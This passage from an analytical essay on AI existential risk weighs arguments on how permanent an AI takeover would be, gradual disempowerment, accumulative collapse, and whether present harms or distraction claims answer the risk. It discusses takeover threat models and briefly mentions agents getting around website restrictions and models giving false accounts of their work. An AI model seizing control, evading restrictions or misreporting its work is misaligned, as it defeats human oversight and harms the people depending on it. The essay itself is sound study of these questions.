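so they would probably be free again within 10,000 years. That is a terribly long time to live under a takeover, but a short one compared with the billion years for which the Earth may stay habitable. Lowering the chance to 0.1% a century would only stretch the same calculation to 100,000 years. The loss is permanent only if the chance of recovery keeps shrinking towards zero, or if people die out first.

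Greaves's definition sets a more practical standard. Assume for simplicity that the future would be worth nothing under AI control and that recovery would restore its full value. The takeover would then be existential by her stricter threshold if people had less than a 10% chance of ever recovering.

There are good reasons to think the chance would shrink. People would forget how to run things that AI had run for generations, while the AI systems might keep improving. Software does not grow old, and its operators can keep copies in many places. If machines did all the work, people could no longer win concessions by striking.

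However, AI control might not be permanent. No government or machine has ever lasted 10,000 years, and AI systems might break down or fight one another. A ruling AI that built a cleverer successor would also have to make sure the successor shared its aims, a problem much like the one its own makers faced. But a struggle between AI systems need not return power to people, and could easily kill them. The case for permanence is therefore plausible for systems that are far more capable than people and do not need them, but weak for systems that can seize control while still relying on human workers.

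### Catastrophe by accumulation

In all the scenarios so far, humanity loses its future through one decisive event or takeover. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts these "decisive" risks, which writers usually attribute to superintelligence, with accumulative ones. On her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience over the years, until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission is minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

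A simple model shows why the total can matter. Let a society's resilience be the largest shock its institutions can take without collapsing, and suppose it starts at 100. A shock of 30 is then painful but survivable. If years of smaller harms have reduced resilience to 25, the same shock brings the institutions down, and anyone who examined only that shock would underestimate the danger.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the process with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm". AI-generated propaganda has made it nearly impossible for people to agree on facts, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and criminals have new ways into computer networks through household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets collapse, riots follow, and people no longer trust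 official information enough to cooperate in restoring order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Each step in this scenario is believable, but the scenario does not show that the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected than any earlier civilisation, and points to COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere within months.

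That answers only half of the objection, because close connections explain how a collapse could become worldwide but not why nobody would recover from it. The pandemic is a poor example of lasting collapse, since the world economy was growing again the following year. A worldwide collapse would still be worse than earlier collapses, because no intact region would be left to send help. To become existential, it would also have to destroy the means of rebuilding, as Bostrom feared might happen after an all-out nuclear war, or lead to a tyranny nobody could remove. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, recovery ends up extremely difficult and irreversible collapse is a real possibility. This is a strong case for a global catastrophe but a much weaker one for an existential catastrophe.

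### How people might lose influence step by step

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a different process, which could happen without a collapse or any AI system disobeying anyone. Economies, cultures and governments serve human interests as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think the main reason is that none of these systems can run without people. If AI could replace people in all of them, that protection would disappear.

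Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because their work is useful. Wages have made up about 60% of American national income for over a century. Once AI can do the work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on human staff and human decisions will lose business to competitors that don't.

Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share going to wages falls from 60% to 6%. Total pay stays the same, so workers can buy as much as before, but they receive a much smaller share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and it could look like prosperity. But if AI companies' demand for land and energy raised the price of both tenfold, the same wages would buy only a tenth as much of either. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is richer than ever. *Dimensional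 Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which people lose their jobs and then cannot afford what they need to survive.

Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined the communities holding it tended to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems came to write, select and pass on most of what people read and watch, ideas could spread even if they harmed everyone who believed them.

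Finally, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to keep enough people willing to serve, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. States funded by oil rely less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position, and automated surveillance and police might let it stop an uprising before it began.

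The obvious remedies can make matters worse. If the government taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income, people can live on it, but they depend on a state that no longer needs them. If people ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, they give the state more power over what they hear. Companies and countries that refuse to automate fall behind those that automate. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of human influence could be "effectively irreversible".

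One weakness in the argument is that the wealth AI produces would still belong to somebody. If human shareholders kept real control of it, the result would be extreme inequality, perhaps rule by a few families, but people would still make the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI systems would work too fast and on too large a scale for their owners to supervise, so ownership would give people less and less control. That is plausible for financial trading, but much less certain for decisions an owner has months to consider.

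### Whether people could take power back

Both of these slow scenarios assume that people put up little resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out feedback that could slow or reverse the process, such as strikes, protest movements and changes of public opinion. People who see what is happening to them will interpret it, organise and fight back. The workers AI threatens are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation were. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI.

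Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws, welfare systems and attitudes to AI, and are likely to adopt it at different speeds. If even one large region kept people in charge, it could set an example for others and perhaps help them.

The historical evidence for resistance is mixed, however. Jedlička cites the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, but admits that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Industrialisation went ahead, and workers gained power only later, through unions and the vote. Factories still needed them then, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI might remove that need. Differences between countries might not last either, if those that automate faster gain a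 military advantage over the rest.

The outcome therefore depends on how completely machines replace people. Kulveit and colleagues observe that past systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, because they relied on people. A country that has automated 90% of its work still relies on the people who do the other 10%, and some of them may be able to shut down the automated work. A loss of human influence at that stage would be serious but reversible. It would become permanent only after machines could also maintain the power stations, build more machines and put down a revolt.

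People might not use their influence while they still had it. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise for a time as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Workers would be doing well while a strike could still change the outcome, so they would have no strong reason to revolt until strikes no longer mattered. This is the best argument that the harm would be permanent in the slow scenarios. But the model is not a forecast, and governments could prepare before wages fell.

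### How much each route depends on superintelligence

Kasirzadeh's collapse scenario requires the least of AI. Much of it needs only systems somewhat better than those of 2026, used carelessly or maliciously by many people, and the systems need no aims of their own. The argument that the damage would be permanent is also weakest for this scenario.

Gradual disempowerment could happen without superintelligence or misaligned AI, but only if AI became good enough and cheap enough to replace people in almost every role, including physical work and the use of force. If AI systems were superhuman at mathematics and hacking but could not repair a power line, people would keep a great deal of influence. A human ruler who wanted to use obedient AI to stay in power forever would also need it to replace human soldiers and technicians.

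The APS systems Carlsmith describes could start a takeover while they still depended on human labour, because they could get people to do whatever the systems could not. But to keep control for thousands of years against people who want it back, the systems would probably have to become independent of that labour and stay well ahead of human opponents. The Existential Risk Observatory's argument that an AI could take its time depends on the same two conditions.

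Killing everyone directly is the only route to an existential outcome that needs no separate argument for permanence. RAND's four requirements do not include superintelligence, and a human group that wanted extinction could supply the intent. But someone or something would have to keep hunting the last survivors after the economy collapsed, and it is hard to see how anything much less capable than a superintelligence could do that.

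If superintelligence is impossible or very distant, the arguments that AI could directly cause extinction or take lasting control are much weaker, but the argument that it could gradually disempower people mostly still holds. These routes can also affect one another. A society whose citizens no longer trusted any source of information would be slow to notice that AI systems were taking control, and even slower to agree on a response. Accumulated harms could therefore make a takeover more likely even if they never caused a permanent collapse themselves.

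## Whether citing present harms answers the existential claim

Each objection so far has targeted a step in the argument, whether AI's power, its aims, or the permanence of the damage. One of the most common replies to warnings about extinction is that AI is already harming people, which doesn't address any of these steps. The Boston Globe reports, for example, that Randal Quran Reid of Atlanta spent nearly a week in jail because a facial recognition system wrongly identified him as a purse thief in a state he had never visited.

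Someone who cites a case like Reid's against the claim that AI poses an existential risk could mean that the harm refutes the claim, that the failures of today's AI are evidence against it, or that people like Reid should take priority.

### Harm now as a refutation

Citing AI's present harms does not refute the existential claim, because AI can do harm now and still cause an existential catastrophe later. In the nineteenth century, coal smoke killed people in industrial cities while carbon dioxide from the same chimneys was starting to warm the planet. The deaths from smoke were not evidence that the carbon dioxide was harmless.

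Few critics would defend the inference in that form, though their wording sometimes suggests it. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at DAIR, list wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. They call these harms the "real threat" and contrast them with an "imagined" power to destroy humanity. "Real" could mean that these harms are more pressing or that the other threat does not exist. The list supports the first claim, but showing that the existential threat is imagined would take a separate argument.

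Bender and Hanna offer reasons to doubt the existential claim. Their book *The AI Con*, as Horgan summarises it in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, describes doom scenarios as an especially clever type of hype. According to the book, such scenarios recycle an old science-fiction plot, credit AI with extraordinary powers, and imply that the public must entrust its fate to the companies that make it. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Bender describing the companies' warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". In Prospect, she also objects that journalists treat people in the industry as the experts and label their critics "sceptics".

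Timnit Gebru's version of the argument is about credibility. Swoboda and colleagues report that in June 2023, at the digital rights conference RightsCon, she questioned why anyone should trust people who switch from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers. She has some standing to ask this because, according to Fortune (2023), she had studied the harms of large language models before companies widely sold products based on them.

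Companies do have a motive to exaggerate, but "unsubstantiated" was a fairer word in 2023 than it is now, because AI has since solved long-standing problems in mathematics and taken over a well-protected simulated network. The word still fits the further claim that AI systems would take control of the world and keep it, which nobody has shown directly.

### Today's failures as evidence

The reply is more relevant if the point is that AI systems are too unreliable to become as powerful as the argument requires. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute (not Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots"), gave a good example in a 2023 interview with The Hub. The *New York Times* had reported that GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and lied to the worker about why. Mitchell looked into it and found that GPT-4 could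 not access the web, and that a person had prompted it throughout, suggested using a hired worker, and typed everything in.

Her correction removed one piece of evidence that AI is dangerous and gave a reason to distrust similar stories. But it described the systems of 2023. The agents of 2026 do have access to the web, and some have got around restrictions on real websites without anyone suggesting it. A sceptic whose argument relies on what AI can't do has to recheck those limits with each generation of systems.

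The weight of such evidence also depends on how surprising the failures are. Suppose someone in 2023 thought it equally likely that AI would or would not outperform experts within 30 years. Early systems would make plenty of mistakes in either case, so say the chance of seeing the errors of 2023 was 90% if powerful AI was coming and 100% if it was not. Seeing them should then lower the person's estimate only slightly, from 50% to

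0.45 / (0.45 + 0.50) ≈ 47%.

The same errors would be much more surprising after 20 years of heavy investment if powerful AI were on its way. If the chance of seeing them in that case were 30%, the estimate would fall to 0.15/0.65, or about 23%. But many of the failures that sceptics cited in 2023 disappeared within three years, which is evidence for a higher estimate.

Some present harms do not come from a lack of ability. A hiring program that copies an employer's past prejudice may have learned exactly what its training data contained, and a surveillance system that follows dissidents works as its buyer wanted. Neither is a reason to expect AI to stay weak. Reid's case does involve a technical error, but the error put him in jail only because people acted on it, so even unreliable software can do great damage if it has authority.

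### Known victims first

The critics' most careful argument is about priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied to the extinction statement on the day of its release, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They accepted that recent progress might have raised the chance of a future AI wiping out humanity. But they were not convinced that reducing this risk was a global priority, because a global priority should be urgent as well as important.

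They asked whether the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If so, they argued, the executives who signed should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments, and the researchers should stop trying to make the systems safe and call for their elimination. If not, the danger depended on a scientific advance that nobody could predict. Meanwhile, AI was already doing concentrated harm, was sure to worsen inequality, and could help governments and corporations take away people's freedom, and society could start reducing those risks immediately. They wanted extreme risks to remain part of the discussion without dominating it. They also wanted people to ask whether a democratic majority anywhere supports building godlike AI at all.

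Lazar and colleagues assumed that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off. That assumption now looks doubtful, since people inside the companies talk about the next few years. This makes their challenge to the executives more pressing, because the companies have kept their data centres running. An executive could answer that closing one company would achieve little while its rivals carried on. Arc Digital notes that leaders of AI companies called for a collective slowdown after Coxon resigned, which is roughly what someone who believed this would ask for. But calling for a slowdown also carries little risk if nobody expects it to happen.

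Urgency depends on when work has to start as well as when the harm arrives. If a danger is 20 years away but takes 25 years to prepare for, the preparation is already overdue, while a danger due next year that takes a week to fix can wait a little. Yoshua Bengio told The Hub that he would be worried even if superhuman AI were 20 years away, because people had needed decades to do "not much" about climate change.

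Margaret Mitchell's objection is about justice. She told Fortune that Geoffrey Hinton enjoyed the privilege of "skipping over" discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography "to worry about something farther off". She was also upset that he had not spoken out during his decade at Google, especially when the company forced out Gebru in 2020. Her objection has force even without comparing numbers of victims. People who build a harmful product, or profit from it, have an obligation to those it has injured, even if there is a larger danger elsewhere.

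But that duty doesn't settle how a government or charity without it should divide its budget. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks, but argues for addressing more urgent harms first because researchers have limited resources. Defending such a ranking requires comparing how probable each harm is, how many people it would affect and how badly, how much a given effort would reduce it, and who has the stronger claim to be helped.

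Suppose $10 million would either prevent 500 wrongful arrests or lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, the second option saves 8,000 lives in expectation, even if we ignore future generations. If the same money would lower the chance by only one in a billion, it saves eight, and many people would prefer to prevent the arrests. Nobody currently knows which figure is closer to the truth. Someone could also choose to prevent the arrests in both cases because they think the state owes protection to people it is about to jail by mistake.

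None of these choices changes the risk. A city may have good reasons to spend its whole budget on ambulances, but an earthquake is still just as likely.

### Blaming people instead of machines

Many critics add that talk of rogue machines draws attention away from the people responsible. Lazar and colleagues argue that a "rogue human" with AI's help will be able to do any given harm long before a rogue AI can, and that the greatest risks from technology have come from people who used it to gather wealth and power. The executives who signed the extinction statement are in the best position to do that, and on this view the regulations they propose would strengthen their position further.

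This is a serious argument about whom to regulate. It also identifies one way to reach an existential outcome, in which a rogue human uses obedient AI to hold power forever. As an objection to the claim that misaligned AI is dangerous, however, it confuses blame with cause. If a dam bursts because its owner saved money on repairs, the owner is to blame, but the valley still floods. Likewise, if a company recklessly released an AI system that then took control, people could rightly blame the company, but the AI would still be in control.

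The claim that human misuse will come first is plausible for fraud, cyberattacks and perhaps biological weapons. At worst, most of these would cause a global catastrophe rather than an existential one. We also learn little about the later danger from the order in which the two arrive, unless dealing with misuse would prevent the later one too.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct an argument that it would, and call it the argument from human frailty. By frailty they mean the ordinary limits of people and organisations, such as poor foresight, selfishness, recklessness and too much trust in a product. These limits can affect how people design, use and regulate AI. In plainer words than theirs, the argument runs as follows.

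1. AI poses an existential risk only if human frailty plays a part.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. There are already good reasons to reduce those frailties, whether or not AI threatens humanity's existence.
4. If people can reduce the risk in this way, and have other reasons to do so, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

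The conclusion is that there is little need to devote significant resources to existential scenarios. This is a claim about priorities, and it could be true even if the risk is high.

The opening premise is hard to defend without making it trivial. Swoboda and colleagues imagine separate groups of researchers, none of them careless, whose results become dangerous when someone combines them. AI systems might also contribute to the research. A defender of the premise can reply that failing to foresee the combination was a human frailty. But then every accident with any technology counts as human frailty, and the advice to reduce frailty gives no practical guidance.

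The step from cause to remedy is also weak. Gravity is a necessary condition of every plane crash, but engineers make flying safer without reducing gravity. Some human limits may be nearly as hard to change, and Swoboda and colleagues cite researchers who think people can't adequately monitor highly general AI. They also observe that Hinton and Yann LeCun, two leading figures in the field, disagree so completely about the risk that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong. This disagreement suggests that human judgement is unreliable here, and people may have only one chance to get a superintelligence right.

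The last premise is the weakest. People can work on recklessness and on takeover scenarios at the same time, and may need to study the scenarios to find out which frailties matter. For example, whether an engineer's habit of believing a model's account of its own work is harmless or disastrous depends on whether models give false accounts, which is a question about the models. The argument does support the more modest claim that many serious risks from AI would shrink if companies and regulators were more careful, and people can want that without believing in superintelligence.

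### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, four scientists debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" in Toronto, as part of the long-running Canadian series the Munk Debates. Bengio and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had helped lead the call for a pause, argued for the motion. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. The motion was purely a factual claim, and it did not specify a date, a kind of AI or a policy.

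In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, Von Wendt (2023) summarised each speaker's position. The Hub published interviews that the moderator had recorded with all four speakers before the debate. Not all of the opposing side's main arguments concerned the motion.

| Argument | Speaker | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers will make AI safe, and will not build it if they can't | LeCun | The motion |
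| AI will have no desire to dominate | LeCun | The motion |
| Good people will have more powerful AI than bad ones | LeCun | The motion |
| Society is resilient enough to absorb the harm | Mitchell | The motion |
| AI will remain below the human level for a long time | Mitchell | When the danger could arise |
| Talk of extinction draws attention from real, short-term risks | Mitchell | Priority and attention |
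| Too much caution stifles innovation | LeCun | Policy |

LeCun's main argument was that AI safety is "just another engineering problem", like the safety of jet engines. People could not have explained in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had built one yet. He pointed out that engineers had also given up on nuclear-powered cars and rockets as too dangerous. His argument answers the motion directly, but it relies on people doing the necessary work. Byrnes (2023), in *Munk AI debate*, compares it to saying that fire is no great threat to a city that has a fire department. That is reasonable for an outside observer to say but not for the fire chief, and LeCun was speaking as one of the people who would have to design the safe systems. He told The Hub that chatbots like ChatGPT were "intrinsically unsafe" and predicted that something more controllable would replace them within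 five years.

Mitchell made the best use of present harms in the interview. She agreed that AI could magnify disinformation and bias and perhaps disrupt economies, but argued that none of these would "rise to the level of existential", because institutions and technologies protect society against sudden shocks. This argument about severity directly addresses the motion. On stage, according to Byrnes, she argued in both her opening and closing statements that even discussing existential risk was a dangerous distraction from misinformation and bias. Byrnes, who supports the motion, replies that this argument assumes the motion is false. He believes AI has more than a 10% chance of causing extinction within 50 years, and says a risk that large deserves attention even if other serious problems get somewhat less. In his view, the risk would deserve no attention if the chance were practically nil.

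Byrnes is right that the distraction argument cannot defeat the motion. His claim that by this logic "everything distracts from everything" is less convincing, because a regulator with 20 staff does have to choose which harms to work on. Someone could also accept his 10% figure and still put present harms first, if nothing anyone did would reduce the risk. Byrnes thought that Bengio, who was on his own side, came close to conceding that the danger mattered only if powerful AI was less than 20 years away. He objects that a meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123 would still be an existential threat.

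Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. The voting system then broke down, so the organisers collected the final votes by email. An early count gave 61% to 39%, but the final tally quoted in the comments on von Wendt's post was 64% to 36%. Although nearly two thirds of voters still supported the motion, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for the opponents, because under the series' rules the side that gains support wins.

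A notice from Munk Debates (2023) said that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinion, but the figures show only the net change. The result would be the same if 10% had moved one way and 7% the other. It is also unclear how many people answered the email. With 1,000 replies, chance alone could easily move the result by three points. So the vote is weak evidence that anyone persuaded the audience, and it does not show which argument was responsible for any change.

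### When larger stakes become an excuse

Advocates of the existential argument also make a mistake when they treat its scale as a reason to disregard smaller harms. In 2023 CNN asked Hinton why he had not spoken up when Gebru lost her job at Google. He answered that her concerns were not "as existentially serious" as the idea of AI becoming more intelligent than humans and taking over.

Hinton's answer is literally true, because discrimination is not an existential catastrophe by any definition, but it doesn't explain his silence. Hardly anything a company does to its staff or customers is existentially serious, so by that standard Google employees would almost never have had to object to anything. In The Boston Globe, Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini praised Hinton for resigning from Google to warn about future AI, but said that people should avoid rhetoric like his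 answer. This criticism came from Hinton's own side, since both were fellows at the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement.

Focusing on one danger does not imply that the others are trivial. In an interview with PBS, Hinton listed fake news, polarisation and unemployment as risks, noted that many other people were discussing these and bias, and said he wanted to talk about a different risk.

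### How far present harms support the existential argument

Present harms also don't prove that AI threatens humanity's existence. A million wrongful arrests would be a terrible injustice, but even on Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, they would pose an existential risk only if they contributed to a collapse from which nobody recovered.

Present harms can provide evidence about their causes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the same structural factors lie behind both present harms and existential risk. They say companies have incentives to put their own interests first and, when competing to turn research models into products, will not make sure the products are safe and unbiased. Byrnes also sees a technical overlap. Large trained models are hard to inspect, which makes it harder to correct a social media algorithm and would also make it harder to control a more dangerous system.

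This evidence bears on some of Carlsmith's premises and not on others. A record of careless releases and weak oversight makes it more likely that companies would deploy a power-seeking system and that people would fail to contain it. Suppose it raises his fourth premise from 65% to 80% and his fifth from 40% to 50%. With his other numbers unchanged, the result is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.95 ≈ 0.079,

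or about 8% instead of 5%. That is a real increase, but most of the argument still rests on other evidence. Biased software says almost nothing about whether AI will be able to outperform people at strategy and science, or whether it would seek power. If no AI system would ever do so, the product would be zero however badly companies behaved.

Different harms are also evidence for different routes to existential catastrophe. A deepfake is slight evidence that AI could help someone deceive a whole population, but it is not evidence of misalignment, because its maker got what he asked for. Automated surveillance is more relevant to permanent tyranny, because it already does part of the work for which past dictators needed many informers.

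The way societies have handled earlier harms offers only limited reassurance. Mitchell expects governments to regulate AI successfully, and Tegmark told The Hub how they came to regulate medicines. Companies asked the public to trust them, some of their drugs killed a lot of people, and governments then stopped relying on self-regulation. Correcting the rules after the damage works well enough when most people survive and keep the power to change them. It could also work in the early stages of a gradual loss of influence, but not after a sudden and permanent takeover.

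Lazar and colleagues ask why anyone should be confident that we can handle the risks of future AI if we won't do the hard work of addressing the risks already here. They mean this as a reason to start with present harms, and it is a good one. It also suggests that any existential danger would be harder to avert.

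## Whether talk of existential risk takes attention from present harms

At the Munk Debate, Melanie Mitchell called discussion of existential risk a dangerous distraction from misinformation and bias. Her claim is true only if present harms get less attention than they would have if nobody had warned of extinction. They could get too little attention for other reasons. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the warnings, so the evidence is indirect and comes from surveys, budgets, laws and news coverage.

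### Four alleged effects

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction claim from newspaper articles, interviews and blog posts. Slightly simplified, the argument runs as follows.

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
   - it lets technology executives dominate policy debates, where they argue for regulating themselves;
   - it leads AI companies to steer public discussion towards future risks;
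   - it leads politicians to propose laws about AI that does not exist yet.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the harms AI causes today.

The conclusion of the distraction argument is that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms. For each effect said to produce this distraction, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms.

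Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew almost eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues see no evidence that warnings of extinction attracted this money. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry, and add that some of the money could pay for work on present harms. Their explanation is plausible, but they do not test it, so they have not ruled out that the warnings increased investment.

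They agree that executives are prominent in policy debates, but attribute this to the wealth and power the executives already had. Tobacco and energy companies dominated debates about their own products while playing down the risks. The comparison shows that an industry can gain influence without talking about doom, but such talk may still have added to the influence of AI executives in 2023. Ruling that out would take evidence such as records of whom ministers met.

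Swoboda and colleagues rely mainly on two cases from 2024 as evidence of what AI companies choose to talk about. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", and whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from taking safety concerns to regulators. Pichai was responding to a public embarrassment, so his remark is weak evidence of what Google talks about when it has a choice.

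The evidence on politicians is also slight. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples show that politicians can attend to present harms while others talk about extinction. But California's legislature spent time debating and passing the bill that Newsom vetoed, time it could have spent on present harms.

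Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because attention to one danger need not reduce attention to another. They concede that some distraction is possible. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data might do nothing about existential risk, so a developer with limited time might have to choose between the two. Overall, they judge the distraction claim "largely unsupported". One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. A more important limitation is that the distraction claim could be true even if none of the four effects were real. Talk of extinction might draw young researchers away from studying discrimination without influencing any executive or politician.

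### Fixed and growing pools of attention

Suppose a newspaper runs 20 articles a month on the dangers of AI, 18 about present harms and 2 about extinction. A famous scientist then warns of extinction, and the paper increases its articles on that risk to 10 a month. If it only has space for 20 articles, coverage of present harms falls from 18 to 10. But if the warning makes editors more interested in AI generally, and the total grows to 40, the paper will run 30 articles about present harms.

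Many cases would fall between these two. If the total grows only to 25, the paper runs just 15 articles on present harms. Present harms lose coverage whenever the total grows by less than the coverage of extinction, which grows by eight articles in this example. The result also depends on whether one counts articles or measures their share of the total. When the total doubles to 40, the share about present harms falls from 90% to 75%, although the number of articles about them rises by two thirds, so a critic and an advocate could both cite accurate figures.

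Whether talk of existential risk takes attention from present harms depends on which resource is limited. A newspaper can cover both by taking space from other subjects, but its only technology reporter has nearly fixed hours, and a parliament has a nearly fixed calendar. Even some critics accept that total attention to AI can grow. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Blake Richards and his co-authors call extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, but accept that discussing it draws policymakers' and the public's attention to AI safety. They worry that using such an emotive issue this way may backfire.

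### Three experiments with headlines

The best evidence about individuals comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. The third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States.

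In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short lead texts about existential threats from AI. Another group read about immediate harms, and another about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across topics.

Participants then rated AI's capability, meaning how likely it was to cause, or be capable of causing, a given problem. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up how probable a harm was with how bad it would be. They added one question about whether each outcome would occur within ten years (likelihood) and another about how significant it would be if it did (impact). The table shows how the headlines about existential threats changed these ratings.

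| Rating | Study | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
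| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. But Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests, three or four p-values would fall below 0.05 by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted values correct for this.

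The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen, but most rose slightly or did not clearly change. The exception was a drop of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2, which narrowly missed the threshold. If that drop is real, reading about extinction made people take harms such as discrimination or job losses less seriously, as critics say it does.

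The drop did not recur in Study 3. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so they are compatible with anything from a fall of roughly 0.2 to a rise of roughly 0.4, but hardly with a fall of 0.42. The study had no British participants, though, so British readers may still react differently. Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion that they found no consistent evidence of distraction is fair, and more cautious than their paper's title.

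Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if they understood existential harm to mean human extinction.

### From opinions to budgets and laws

These experiments measured what people thought just after reading five headlines, and months of heavy coverage might have a different effect. Participants could also give every danger the top score, whereas institutions have to divide limited time among them. If a parliamentary committee has ten days for hearings on AI and spends six on loss of control, only four are left for everything else, even if its members are as worried about discrimination as before.

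*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple version of the claim that talk of existential risk distracts individuals from present harms, but says that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

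In another experiment, reported in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) did make people choose between messages about AI. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four messages and asking which was most compelling and which least. They wanted to find messages that would move people to act, for example by signing a petition.

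Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk did worst overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and several co-authors work for campaign groups that want the public to demand regulation, partly because they fear human extinction. They advise campaigning on jobs and children instead. If they are right, campaigning on present harms could draw support to measures against existential risk, which is the reverse of the distraction claim.

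The result makes it less likely that talk of extinction is drawing the public's attention away from other concerns. But Trippenbach and colleagues also point out that when the public ranks an issue low, insiders and institutions mostly decide policy on it. AI ranks low in Gallup's polls, where only about half a percent of Americans name it or other advances in technology as the country's most important problem. A few conversations about extinction might therefore lead a minister to neglect discrimination, and surveys of voters would not detect this.

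### What changed in 2023

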